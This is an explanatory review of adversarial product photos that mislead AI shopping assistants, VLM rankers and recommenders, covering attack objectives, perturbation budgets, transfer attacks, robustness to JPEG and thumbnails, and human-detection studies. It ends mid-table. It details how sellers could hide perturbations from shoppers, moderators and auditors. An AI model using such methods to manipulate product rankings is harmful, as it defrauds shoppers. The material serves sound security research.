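# Adversarial product images: attack strength, visibility and human detection

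## How a product photo can mislead software that chooses products

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a computer model misjudges it while people see nothing wrong. Since 2013, researchers have known efficient ways to make such images for neural networks, and can use them to push an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) towards almost any answer they like. The technique has a commercial use in online shopping, where software built on image models recommends products, orders search results and sometimes picks an item outright. On a marketplace, the sellers supply the photos. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) pointed out that the seller may be the attacker, because the photos influence the ranking and large shops find it impractical to photograph a whole catalogue themselves.

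In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the pixels in a photo of a watch that sells for about $50, so that image models would read the image as something close to a $10,000 Rolex Submariner. A person still sees the cheap watch in the new photo, but every assistant in the test now recommended it over a $440 Casio.

The amount of money at risk from misleading product photos depends on how people use the software. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend. But *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle a transaction for them. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*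 (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. For now, more money is at risk when the software advises shoppers or ranks products and a person still makes the purchase.

### From a photo to a list of numbers

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. An image encoder is a neural network that turns this grid into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP on very large collections of images with accompanying text, adjusting the network until each image's embedding is near that of its own text and far from those of other texts. As a result, photos of two similar watches have embeddings that are close together,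 while those of a watch and a sofa are far apart. The distances between embeddings carry the information, and the individual numbers mean little. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as arrows and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (Yada, Akiyama et al., 2025) describes a clear working example, the recommendation system at Mercari, a Japanese second-hand marketplace with more than 20 million monthly users. Mercari's engineers fine-tuned (further trained) a public SigLIP encoder on a million pairs of product photos and titles. When a seller lists an item, the encoder turns the photo into 768 numbers, which a compression step reduces to 128. When a customer opens a product page, the system searches tens of millions of these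 stored lists for the ones nearest to that product's, drops items whose price is far from the product's, and reorders the rest by category. In a live test, the new encoder raised clicks on recommended items by 50% over the old one, so these numbers affect what people look at.

An altered photo would enter this system at the encoder, and the search for similar items does not use the pixels again. But the price rule happens to limit the damage in the watch case, because it would probably remove a $50 watch from the Rolex's page even if their embeddings were close.

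Search rankers combine the photo with other evidence. The ranking model at the Chinese retailer JD.com uses embeddings from more than one kind of product data, along with each customer's past behaviour. *MMRM* (2026) reports a 0.42% rise in click-through in a week-long live test, after which the company fully deployed the system. One doctored photo presumably has less effect there than in a recommender that uses only images.

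Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, also begin with an encoder. In Qwen3-VL, an open model used in several of the attack studies, the encoder produces features for small patches of the image, and a second, smaller network merges each two-by-two block of features into one "visual token" (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model then processes these tokens alongside the words of the request. A VLM therefore uses many embeddings per photo, each covering a small part of it, instead of a single one. It still depends just as heavily on the encoder, because the language model receives the image only through the encoder's output.

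Such a model can rank products. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a VLM receives a customer's query and ten products, each with a photo and a description, and writes out a ranking. This kind of model can also drive a shopping agent, a program that compares, recommends or buys products for a user. The agent in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) takes a screenshot of a product grid, names the item to buy and explains the choice. The study also tested a version that received a text list without images, so an adversarial photo could not affect it.

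### The attacker's problem

A change too small to notice can make an encoder mistake a $50 watch for a Rolex because a photo contains so many colour values. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them. Suppose that raising one value by a single unit moves the image's embedding slightly closer to the Rolex's, and that lowering another does the same. Neither change matters alone, but if every value shifts a little in whichever direction helps, nearly 200,000 tiny contributions add up and can move the embedding into a different region. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, which is why an encoder does not mistake an ordinary grainy photo for a Rolex. Why encoders respond to patterns that people ignore is still debated. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, suggests that models may rely on features that do not line up with human perception.

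The attacker's problem then fits on one line:

$$\max_{x'} \; S(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original photo, x′ is the altered one, and S(x′) is the strength of the model's preference for the product when it receives the altered photo. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single colour value, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. With a budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every value in the photo can change by the full 8.

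Studies use different quantities for S. For the watch, Zhang and colleagues used the similarity between the altered photo's embedding and that of a Rolex photo. Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, moved the embedding towards a false description and away from the true one, so that a listing with one planter would register as having five. Du and colleagues maximised the probability that the ranker writes a list with the seller's product at the top. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, drew the model's attention to the seller's photo. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each part of a screenshot contributes to the answer.

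Researchers agree more on the budget, which limits how much an attack can change an image's colour values. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies agents told to buy the cheapest item, calls 8/255 the typical budget, and Seip and Hein use the same figure. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, call 8/255 the "imperceptible tier" and 64/255 the perceptible one. These names are conventions and don't guarantee that a change is invisible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even at 4/255 or 8/255 their alterations can show in high-resolution photos.

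Some attacks set no fixed cap on how much the photo can change. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), an attack on recommenders, instead maximises the product's extra exposure minus a weighted penalty for how different the photo looks. This formula is less tidy than a cap, but the seller's trade-off between more influence on the model and more risk that somebody notices is explicit in it.

### What the attacker can inspect

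To work out which way to change each pixel, the attacker needs access to a model's internal workings. In a white-box attack, that model is the one that will receive the photo. NIST describes full knowledge of the model as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for worst-case testing. The assumption is more plausible in shopping than it sounds, because companies build agents on models that anyone can download. Seip and Hein found that photos made using an open model also worked on fine-tuned versions of it, so a company's private retraining does not by itself protect an agent.

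An attacker builds a transfer attack on public models and then uses it on a closed one. Zhang and colleagues could submit photos to the commercial assistants and read the replies, but they knew nothing about the weights or design of the underlying models, so they used public CLIP encoders as stand-ins. Transfer attacks can work because different networks trained for similar purposes tend to have overlapping boundaries between categories, according to research that NIST reviews. A photo that crosses the boundary in one network often crosses it in another, though not always, and a transfer attack usually has to alter the photo more than one built on the target model itself to get the same result.

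An attacker may also know only part of the system, which security researchers call a grey-box attack. In Lin and colleagues' main tests, the attacker knows which VLM the agent runs on but does not know that a filter cleans the photo first.

These differences affect how widely a result applies. For instance, Du and colleagues describe a seller who cannot see the marketplace's ranker and relies on similar open models instead, but they ran all their experiments with full access to one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their figures are therefore evidence about white-box attacks, and applying them to an unknown ranker means assuming the attacks would work as well there.

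### Reading a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. To interpret it, readers need to know how often the model would do the same without an attack. When an agent chooses among five products, as in Seip and Hein's mock shop, an unaltered photo wins about 20% of the time, so a success rate of 30% would be a modest gain.

An attack's success rate also depends on the agent's competence. The best agent available to Wu and colleagues completed only 17% of the ordinary tasks in their benchmark. An agent that weak would also often fail to do what the attacker wanted, and the low success rate would look like robustness. So they kept only tasks that the agent could do, on which it succeeded 82% of the time without interference, and reported their 75% attack success rate beside that number. For rankers, a yes-or-no measure can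 miss most of the effect. Du and colleagues instead counted places gained, and found that altering the photo alone raised a product by 1.3 places on average in a list of ten.

A published success rate may also understate what a seller could achieve with repeated tries. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can test their images privately and post only one that works. If each version had a 30% chance of success and the chances were independent, ten versions would give a 97% chance of at least one success. The actual chance would probably be lower, because a model that resists one version of a photo will tend to resist the next, but it would still be higher than 30%.

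### Who has to accept the photo

A seller could mislead the software without hiding the manipulation, for example by writing "best choice" across the photo. Seip and Hein tested text on images as a comparison, but ruled it out as a realistic attack because people spot it easily. A seller could also upload a picture of a real Rolex, which would mislead both the assistant and the customer, but once the watch arrived, the listing would be proof of fraud. An adversarial photo avoids this problem because it shows the watch that is actually for sale. Wu and colleagues assume for the same reason that a seller would leave the product description unchanged, since readers notice odd wording, whereas a seller could plausibly deny tampering with a photo that is only slightly disturbed.

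These images also differ from ordinary salesmanship because their edits are concealed. A better background or more flattering lighting is in plain view. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) showed that such visible edits also shift the choices of both VLMs and people, in tests with nine leading models and 154 human participants.

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's response advances the attacker's aim and an observer accepts the exchange, including the image, as ordinary. An attack therefore fails if the assistant still picks the Casio, or if it picks the cheap watch but the photo is obviously doctored. Studies usually measure the model's response directly but use ε as a proxy for whether an observer would notice the change. Lin and colleagues had two annotators sort 200 altered product photos into categories, and they did so at least as accurately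 as with clean photos. However, this task doesn't test whether people notice that a photo has been tampered with.

Whether anyone notices an altered photo depends largely on who is looking. Seip and Hein have in mind a shopper who is thinking about watches and glances at a small picture among several others. Since few people let an agent pay on its own, this glance still happens before most purchases. It is a weak check, and a seller loses only one sale when a shopper finds the photo odd, so the attack can still be profitable if enough others buy.

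Du and colleagues call the person who reviews a photo at upload the human moderator. Moderators judge whether a listing breaks the marketplace's rules, and they normally have no earlier version of the photo to compare it with. Their decision affects far more people than a shopper's does, because rejecting a photo removes it for every customer.

For commercial fraud, Zhang and colleagues choose a third observer, the auditor, a person or program that examines the photo later, perhaps after a complaint. An auditor has a reason to be suspicious and time to enlarge the image, and may also have the assistant's answer, which can reveal the attack. In one of their tests, the assistant Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and described them as having "Air Jordan styling", naming the product the attackers had imitated.

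The seller needs the photo to look like a routine upload, even if it has visible flaws, so that an auditor can't prove that the seller manipulated it. Bad cameras and heavy compression also leave grain and blotches, and Seip and Hein expect people who notice anything at a budget of 8/255 to take it for a low-quality image. The best evidence would be the original file, since subtracting it from the listed photo reveals the perturbation, but only the seller has that file.

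## How the size of an image change relates to what people see

The perturbation budget ε limits how much the numbers in an image file can change, not how visible the change is to shoppers, moderators and auditors. At 8/255, the red, green and blue values of a mid-grey pixel, all 128, can each change to anything from 120 to 136, so the pixel may turn slightly pink or green as well as lighter or darker. One such pixel is very hard to find, but an attack usually alters nearly all the pixels, and ε doesn't describe the pattern they form. Fine grain, broad blotches and an even darkening of the whole photo can all have the same ε.

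Researchers have mostly adopted such limits out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with a pixel norm, a formula that reduces all the pixel differences to one number, such as the largest. Half of the 27 used it because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that it matches human perception. The limits have also become looser. According to Seip and Hein, attacks on VLMs and agents use 8/255 to 16/255, while earlier work on classifiers also tried limits as tight as 1/255.

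### Scoring a whole photo

Since ε records only the largest change, many studies also report a score that compares the altered photo with the original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB), where a higher figure means a closer match:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared changes over all colour values. If every value changes by the full 8 units allowed by a budget of 8/255, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 dB. The PSNR is about 36 dB for a budget of 4/255, 24 dB for 16/255 and 18 dB for 32/255, so each doubling of ε lowers it by about 6 dB. These are the lowest PSNRs possible for each budget. If the changes are instead spread evenly between −8 and +8, the MSE drops to about 21 and the PSNR rises to 35 dB.

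*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) points out that PSNR is basically a measure of pixel distance. It depends on the total squared change, so moving the same changes from a busy part of the photo to a blank one would not affect the PSNR.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) does take the surroundings into account. It compares the two photos patch by patch, usually in windows of 11 by 11 pixels, and then averages the results:

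$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness and σ² is the variance of that brightness, which is large in a strongly textured patch and zero in a flat one. The covariance σₓₓ′ is high when the original and altered patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants, C₁ ≈ 6.5 and C₂ ≈ 58.5, prevent division by zero. Identical photos score 1, and *Understanding SSIM* (2020) notes that people generally take a score of 0.99 or more to mean that two images are indistinguishable.

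### The same noise on different surfaces

Suppose that an attack adds noise of ±8 to a flat, light-grey patch, raising half the pixels by 8 and lowering the other half. The average brightness stays the same, so the first pair of brackets in the numerator cancels with the first pair below it. The original patch has no variance, the altered one has a variance of 8² = 64, and the covariance is zero:

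$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{0 + 58.5}{0 + 64 + 58.5} \approx 0.48$$

Now put the same noise on a patch of coarse knitwear with a variance of 1,000, where a typical pixel is already about 32 units lighter or darker than the average. If the noise is unrelated to the knit, the altered patch has a variance of 1,064 and the covariance is 1,000:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2{,}000 + 58.5}{1{,}000 + 1{,}064 + 58.5} \approx 0.97$$

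Both patches have an ε of 8/255 and a PSNR of 30 dB, yet one scores half as much as the other.

Pure white pixels are already at 255, so their values can only fall. When the attack applies the same ±8 change, half the pixels drop to 247 and the rest stay at 255. The average brightness falls to 251, which barely affects SSIM, and the variance is 16 instead of 64. SSIM is 58.5/74.5, or about 0.79, and PSNR is 33 dB. The limit at 255 therefore halves the mean squared change, but a plain white area has no texture to hide the remaining noise.

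An attack could also lower every white pixel by 8. This would turn the patch an even, very light grey, with an SSIM above 0.999 and a PSNR of 30 dB, but on a white web page the photo might show up as a faint grey box. *Understanding SSIM* found that this weakness of SSIM is general. Fairly large changes in brightness near white hardly affect the score, while a hard-to-see change of 2 units near black can lower it sharply.

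### What the eye picks up

When a background pattern such as knitwear is strong enough to be visible, anything on top of it needs more contrast before people notice it. Vision researchers call this contrast masking. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to adversarial images in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*. They observed that standard attacks leave recognisable structures in uniform regions, and compared them with attacks confined to visually complex regions. Their 35 participants judged the confined attacks identical to the original much more often, even though confining an attack to fewer pixels generally means changing each of those pixels more. A perturbation with a larger ε can therefore be harder to see than one with a smaller ε. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that attacks which minimise a pixel norm are only "accidentally" hard to detect.

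How visible a change is also depends on how fine its pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field, which is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, report that the eye is most sensitive at 2 to 4 cycles per degree and less sensitive to finer or coarser patterns. They assume a full-HD screen viewed from three times its height, where one degree covers about 60 pixels. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next then has 30 cycles per degree, far above the peak, which corresponds to light-dark pairs 15 to 30 pixels wide.

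*Understanding SSIM* compares two altered copies of a photo. One has a pixel-sized checkerboard of +6 and −6 added to it, and the other has the reverse checkerboard, so nearly every pixel differs by 12 units between them. The paper describes the visual effect as little or none, yet SSIM rates the copies as very dissimilar, with negative values at many pixels.

Making a pattern finer hides it much more when the pattern is faint than when it is strong. Hammou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people matched the apparent contrast of stripes ranging from coarse to fine. At low contrast, stripes of medium width looked strongest, but at high contrast the differences between widths almost disappeared. Making a very large perturbation fine-grained therefore does little to hide it.

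### Where the scores and people disagree

Hammou and colleagues compared 34 image and video quality measures with data from vision experiments and found that common ones do not fully match human vision. PSNR is equally sensitive to coarse and fine patterns and does not account for masking, where detail in an image hides changes to it. SSIM is most sensitive to the finest patterns, so it exaggerates pixel-level grain and understates the medium-sized blotches that people see best.

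Their result on masking is also a reason for caution in comparing the grey patch with the knitwear. When they placed test patterns on increasingly strong backgrounds, people needed more contrast to see the patterns, but the contrast needed to produce a given drop in SSIM hardly rose. So although SSIM can change in the right direction when texture is present, the difference between 0.48 and 0.97 does not estimate how much harder the noise is to see.

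A newer score, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), uses a neural network trained for another task, usually recognising objects, as a stand-in for human vision. It compares the network's internal responses to the two images, position by position and at several depths, and combines the differences. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean less similar images. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested the idea by collecting 484,000 judgements from people who saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. People's choices were 73.9% consistent with one another. Three ordinary recognition networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for both SSIM and plain pixel distance, and 50% for guessing. The networks closed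 about half of the gap between the older measures and people.

The evidence is mixed on how well distance measures match what people see in adversarial images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) asked participants whether altered and original images differed, and found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and the share who answered "different". But *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested people on small changes like those an inspector would face, and found that pixel norms, SSIM and distances between a deep network's embeddings all fail to fit human perception. These results can both be true because the 0.94 correlation is between average distances and how often people noticed a difference, and a measure can rank attacks well on average while misjudging individual photos. LPIPS is therefore better suited to comparing two attacks than to certifying that one listing looks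 unaltered.

All of these scores can misjudge colour changes. Many SSIM calculations first convert the photo to greyscale, and *Understanding SSIM* shows that pairs of plainly different colours can then score about 0.99. Scores can also overstate colour changes. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which alters photos to protect them from misuse by video generators, makes its changes in a colour system that separates lightness from hue. It argues that people notice these changes less, yet its images had the lowest SSIM of the six methods compared. In Hammou and colleagues' tests, LPIPS generally overstated colour differences relative to brightness differences.

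Pixel distance can also be large when an image has barely moved. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that people can barely tell when someone has slightly shifted or rotated an image, although nearly every pixel may change. LPIPS has a milder version of this problem. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it gave an LPIPS of 0.074, slightly more than the 0.067 for an adversarial perturbation at 8/255. Saving the image as a near-lossless JPEG gave only 0.006. The study calls its perturbation small rather than invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority of images.

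### When a fixed budget looks worse than none

A higher limit on how much an image may change does not always mean a lower similarity score. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) altered 1,000 photos to protect privacy, so that a VLM would overlook one object and still describe the rest. It tested two VLMs with limits of 20/255 and 51/255, and with no limit.

| Study | Budget | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
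|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* | 8/255 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, BLIP-2 | 20/255 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, BLIP-2 | 51/255 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, BLIP-2 | none | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, InstructBLIP | 20/255 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, InstructBLIP | 51/255 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
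| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, InstructBLIP | none | 0.86 | 0.13 |

The privacy attack at 20/255 scored better than the VLM confidence study's attack at 8/255. These budgets are maximums, and the privacy attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so it may leave much of its budget unused. The two studies also used different photos and may have used different software to calculate SSIM. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares common SSIM programs that make different design choices. Small differences in score between papers are therefore weak evidence that one attack is less visible than another.

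Comparisons within the privacy study are safer. Surprisingly, on both VLMs, photos made with a budget of 51/255 scored worse on visual quality than photos made with no limit. The 51/255 budget did not reliably make the attack stronger either. BLIP-2 still found the hidden object in 12% of photos with that budget and 6% without a limit, while InstructBLIP found it in 8% and 11%. The smaller budget of 20/255 gave the cleanest photos, but BLIP-2 still found the object in 31% of them and InstructBLIP in 40%. The 51/255 result therefore does not show that budgets in general make photos look worse.

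Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the result to texture. They saw the noise most clearly in flat regions and least in busy ones, which suggests that the tolerable amount of change varies by region. A single cap ignores this variation, ruling out a few large changes in a busy region, where they might go unnoticed, while permitting moderate changes across a plain background. The explanation fits what is known about masking, but it remains a hypothesis about where each attack put its changes, because an attack without a cap could also make visible changes to the background.

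### Product photos on a marketplace page

Online shops usually show products on plain backgrounds. Amazon's *Non-white background* requires the main image of a US listing to have a pure white background, with all three colour values at 255. Amazon's 2026 guidance asks that the product fill 85% to 100% of the frame, but a shoe or a watch still leaves white around its outline, where nothing masks added noise. Such noise also technically breaks the rule, since a value of 247 is not pure white, though compression can leave off-white pixels around a product too.

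*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* tests an attack that adds noise to real product images in steps. Average SSIM fell from 0.965 after 10 steps to 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. The study reports that noise began to show beyond 20 steps, mostly as an unnatural texture in the solid white background, so it limits its attacks to 20 steps. The noise was visible at 30 steps even though the SSIM of 0.914 was higher than the 0.89 of the perturbations in the VLM confidence study, which were mostly hard to spot. Part of the reason may be that SSIM averages over the whole photo. If half the photo is knitwear scoring 0.97 and the other half is white background scoring 0.79, the average is 0.88, but a person looking for flaws can focus on the white half.

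The size of the photo on screen changes what people can see, but PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS don't account for it. Amazon recommends at least 1,600 pixels on the longest side in its guidance, and its *Technical image file requirements* lists more than 1,000 as preferred so that customers can zoom in. The same photo may be tiny in search results. Lin and colleagues used photos of 176 by 176 pixels on their mock shop page. Shrinking a 1,600-pixel photo to that size merges about 83 original pixels into each new one. If the noise moves each pixel value up or down by 8 independently, averaging reduces it to less than one unit. The shopper then sees a clean thumbnail, and an agent that reads a screenshot of the page receives almost none of the noise.

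To reach an agent that sees the thumbnail, a change must shift neighbouring pixels together in patches about nine pixels wide, so a light-dark pair is about 18 pixels across in the original. When a shopper opens the full-size view on a screen with 60 pixels per degree, that is about 3.3 cycles per degree, where the eye is most sensitive. Changes coarse enough to survive in the thumbnail are therefore the easiest to see in the zoom view, particularly on white. To reach the marketplace's own ranker, changes need not be this coarse if it receives the full-size file.

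The more viewers zoom in, the finer the noise they can see. Grain that alternates from pixel to pixel has 30 cycles per degree at full size, 7.5 when enlarged four times and just under 4 when enlarged eight times, unless the software smooths it.

Marketplaces may also process a photo before anyone sees it. According to O'Reilly's *Getting Your Photos Ready for eBay*, an older guide for sellers, eBay's picture service converts uploads to its preferred resolution. Amazon recommends JPEG. This format saves space by describing each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounding the amount of each. Rounding can return a slightly altered amount to its original value, which removes part of the perturbation. Lin and colleagues estimated how often this would happen in their images. Their estimates correlated only weakly with how well JPEG protected the model, so rounding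 explains at most part of that protection.

Compression can greatly weaken an attack that doesn't account for it. Lin and colleagues cite a test by Seip and Hein in which JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting, cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, about the rate for an unaltered photo in a choice among five. When the attack accounted for compression, it succeeded 53.3% of the time.

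Lin and colleagues tested photos prepared to withstand web processing, with a budget of 64/255, which lets a mid-grey value of 128 become anything from 64 to 192. The photos succeeded on 37 of 60 shop pages, and on 31 after the researchers had halved their size, compressed them and enlarged them again. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations that work after real web processing are perceptible. But the 53.3% result for compression alone suggests that some smaller changes can survive at least that step.

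## How often people notice adversarial images in experiments

Similarity scores only roughly indicate what people see, so several research groups have tested directly whether people notice adversarial images. Their results seem to conflict. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, people flagged 27% of the altered images in one experiment and more than 80% in another. However, the experiments used different attacks and different test conditions, including what the researchers told people beforehand and whether people could compare an image with its original.

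### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose someone looks at 100 altered images and 100 clean ones, and calls 90 of the altered images altered. This hit rate of 90% means little if they also call 80 of the clean images altered, a false-alarm rate of 80%, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by calling every image altered.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

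$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The formula comes from a simple model of how people decide. Each image looks odd to the viewer to some degree. Clean images vary in how odd they look, because some are naturally grainy, and altered images vary around a higher average. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the person above, d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, which is poor. A d′ of 0 means that a person can't tell altered images from clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, a person can get at most 69% of answers right with a d′ of 1 and 84% with a d′ of 2.

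d′ is useful because it separates how well people can see alterations from how readily they report them. In the model, a viewer calls an image altered when its oddness passes a personal cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged. A shopper reluctant to accuse anyone and an auditor looking for fraud could therefore have the same d′ but very different hit rates.

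### Judging images one at a time

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, a transfer attack that alters a photo of one thing so that a VLM describes another. The researchers also tested the altered images on people. Participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 altered and 25 clean, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They knew they were looking for alterations, and random guessing would have been right 50% of the time on average. The published results are averages over ten groups of participants. The paper does not report the group sizes, the viewing time, or whether participants also saw the originals of the altered images.

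At 16/255, participants caught 42% of the altered images and correctly passed 98% of the clean ones, so their false-alarm rate was 2%. At 8/255, they caught 27.4% and correctly passed 93.1%, a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. Both rates are available here, so d′ can be calculated:

$$16/255: \quad d' = z(0.42) - z(0.02) = -0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85$$

$$8/255: \quad d' = z(0.274) - z(0.069) = -0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88$$

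Zhao and colleagues stress that participants missed 58% of the altered images at 16/255 even though they were looking for them. These misses came partly from caution. Sensitivity was fairly high (d′ = 1.85), but participants called only 22% of all the images altered, although half of them were. With the same sensitivity and a cut-off halfway between the averages for clean and altered images, they would have caught about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 18% of the clean ones. Caution explains less at 8/255, where participants using the halfway cut-off would still have missed a third of the altered images and wrongly flagged a third of the clean ones.

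The d′ of 1.85 is a loose estimate because z changes quickly for shares close to zero. The groups' false-alarm rates had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If the true rate were 0.4% instead of 2%, d′ would be 2.45, and if it were 3.6%, d′ would be 1.60. The same calculation for 8/255 gives a range of 0.73 to 1.08, so halving the budget clearly made the images harder to spot.

False alarms more than tripled at the smaller budget, which is odd because the clean images were no stranger. Perhaps people who found few obvious alterations began to suspect ordinary grain and compression marks.

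In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. All 40 were altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, 30% of those from the original M-Attack and 32% of those from M-Attack-V2.

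These figures are not detection rates, because participants had to pick 20 of the 40 images and would average 50% whatever they could see. A high share for one attack also lowers the shares for the others. If the researchers had left out AnyAttack and still asked for half the images, the other three attacks would have averaged 50% instead of 39%. The experiment also had no clean images, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate or d′. The 30% for M-Attack therefore doesn't mean that 70% of its images would pass unnoticed.

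AnyAttack was the easiest attack to see and the two versions of M-Attack were the hardest. The difference between those two versions was not meaningful, because individual participants varied by 8 to 10 points. The amount of change explains only part of this ranking. By the paper's distance measures, M-Attack changed the average colour value by about 8 units out of 255 and M-Attack-V2 by about 10, compared with 14 for AnyAttack and 15 for SSA-CWA. Participants picked SSA-CWA's images much less often than AnyAttack's, even though SSA-CWA changed the images slightly more, so the form of the noise evidently matters as well as its size.

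### The bird-photo survey

The figure of more than 80% comes from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025). The researchers wanted to know how people perceive different values of ε. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and used 224-by-224-pixel bird photos altered to mislead image classifiers.

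The survey began with two lessons. The first showed participants a clean photo and one altered at 8/255. The second showed them a clean photo and one altered at 1/255, so they could see how hard the task could be. Each person then judged 50 images, made up of ten photos that each appeared clean and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Because 40 of the 50 images were altered, someone who called every image altered would have been right 80% of the time.

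People almost always missed the smallest changes, at 1/255, but identified a majority of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka show how often participants flagged clean images only on a chart, so an exact d′ isn't available. The false-alarm rate was presumably low, because participants rarely flagged images altered at 1/255, which look almost the same as clean ones. Even if it had been 20%, d′ at 8/255 would have been about 1.7, nearly twice the 0.88 for M-Attack-V2 at the same budget.

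Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. People in the bird survey had just seen what an alteration at 8/255 looks like. They also saw each bird five times, so they could notice that one copy was grainier than another, which a moderator with a single upload can't do. The studies also used different attacks, and the comparison of four attacks at 16/255 shows how much the choice of attack can matter. The published results aren't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

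Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images altered at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks, and that smaller changes are more dangerous. That conclusion is reasonable for those attacks and for people with that much preparation, but the results for M-Attack-V2 show that it doesn't hold for every image altered at 8/255.

### Attack success beside human accuracy

A change that nobody notices is harmless if it also fails to mislead the model. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) measured both whether attacks misled a model and whether people noticed the changes. They attacked a system that decides whether two photos show the same person, using four methods that send the system many trial images and observe its responses. They tested visibility by paying 110 workers per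 attack on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks.

Each worker first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one, then judged ten faces, some clean and some altered, as "altered", "not altered" or "cannot tell". Eleven people judged each face, and the researchers compared the majority answer with the truth. Of the altered images, they included only those that had fooled the system. Their measure of human accuracy combines clean and altered images, so it can't be split into hits and false alarms.

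In this study, ε limits the total change to the photo, apparently calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ε of 16 here is on a different scale from 16/255. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of attacks that fooled the system and the second is human accuracy.

| ε (total change) | NES | Bandits | SimBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85% / 47% | 89% / 42% | 41% / 56% | 86% / 71% |
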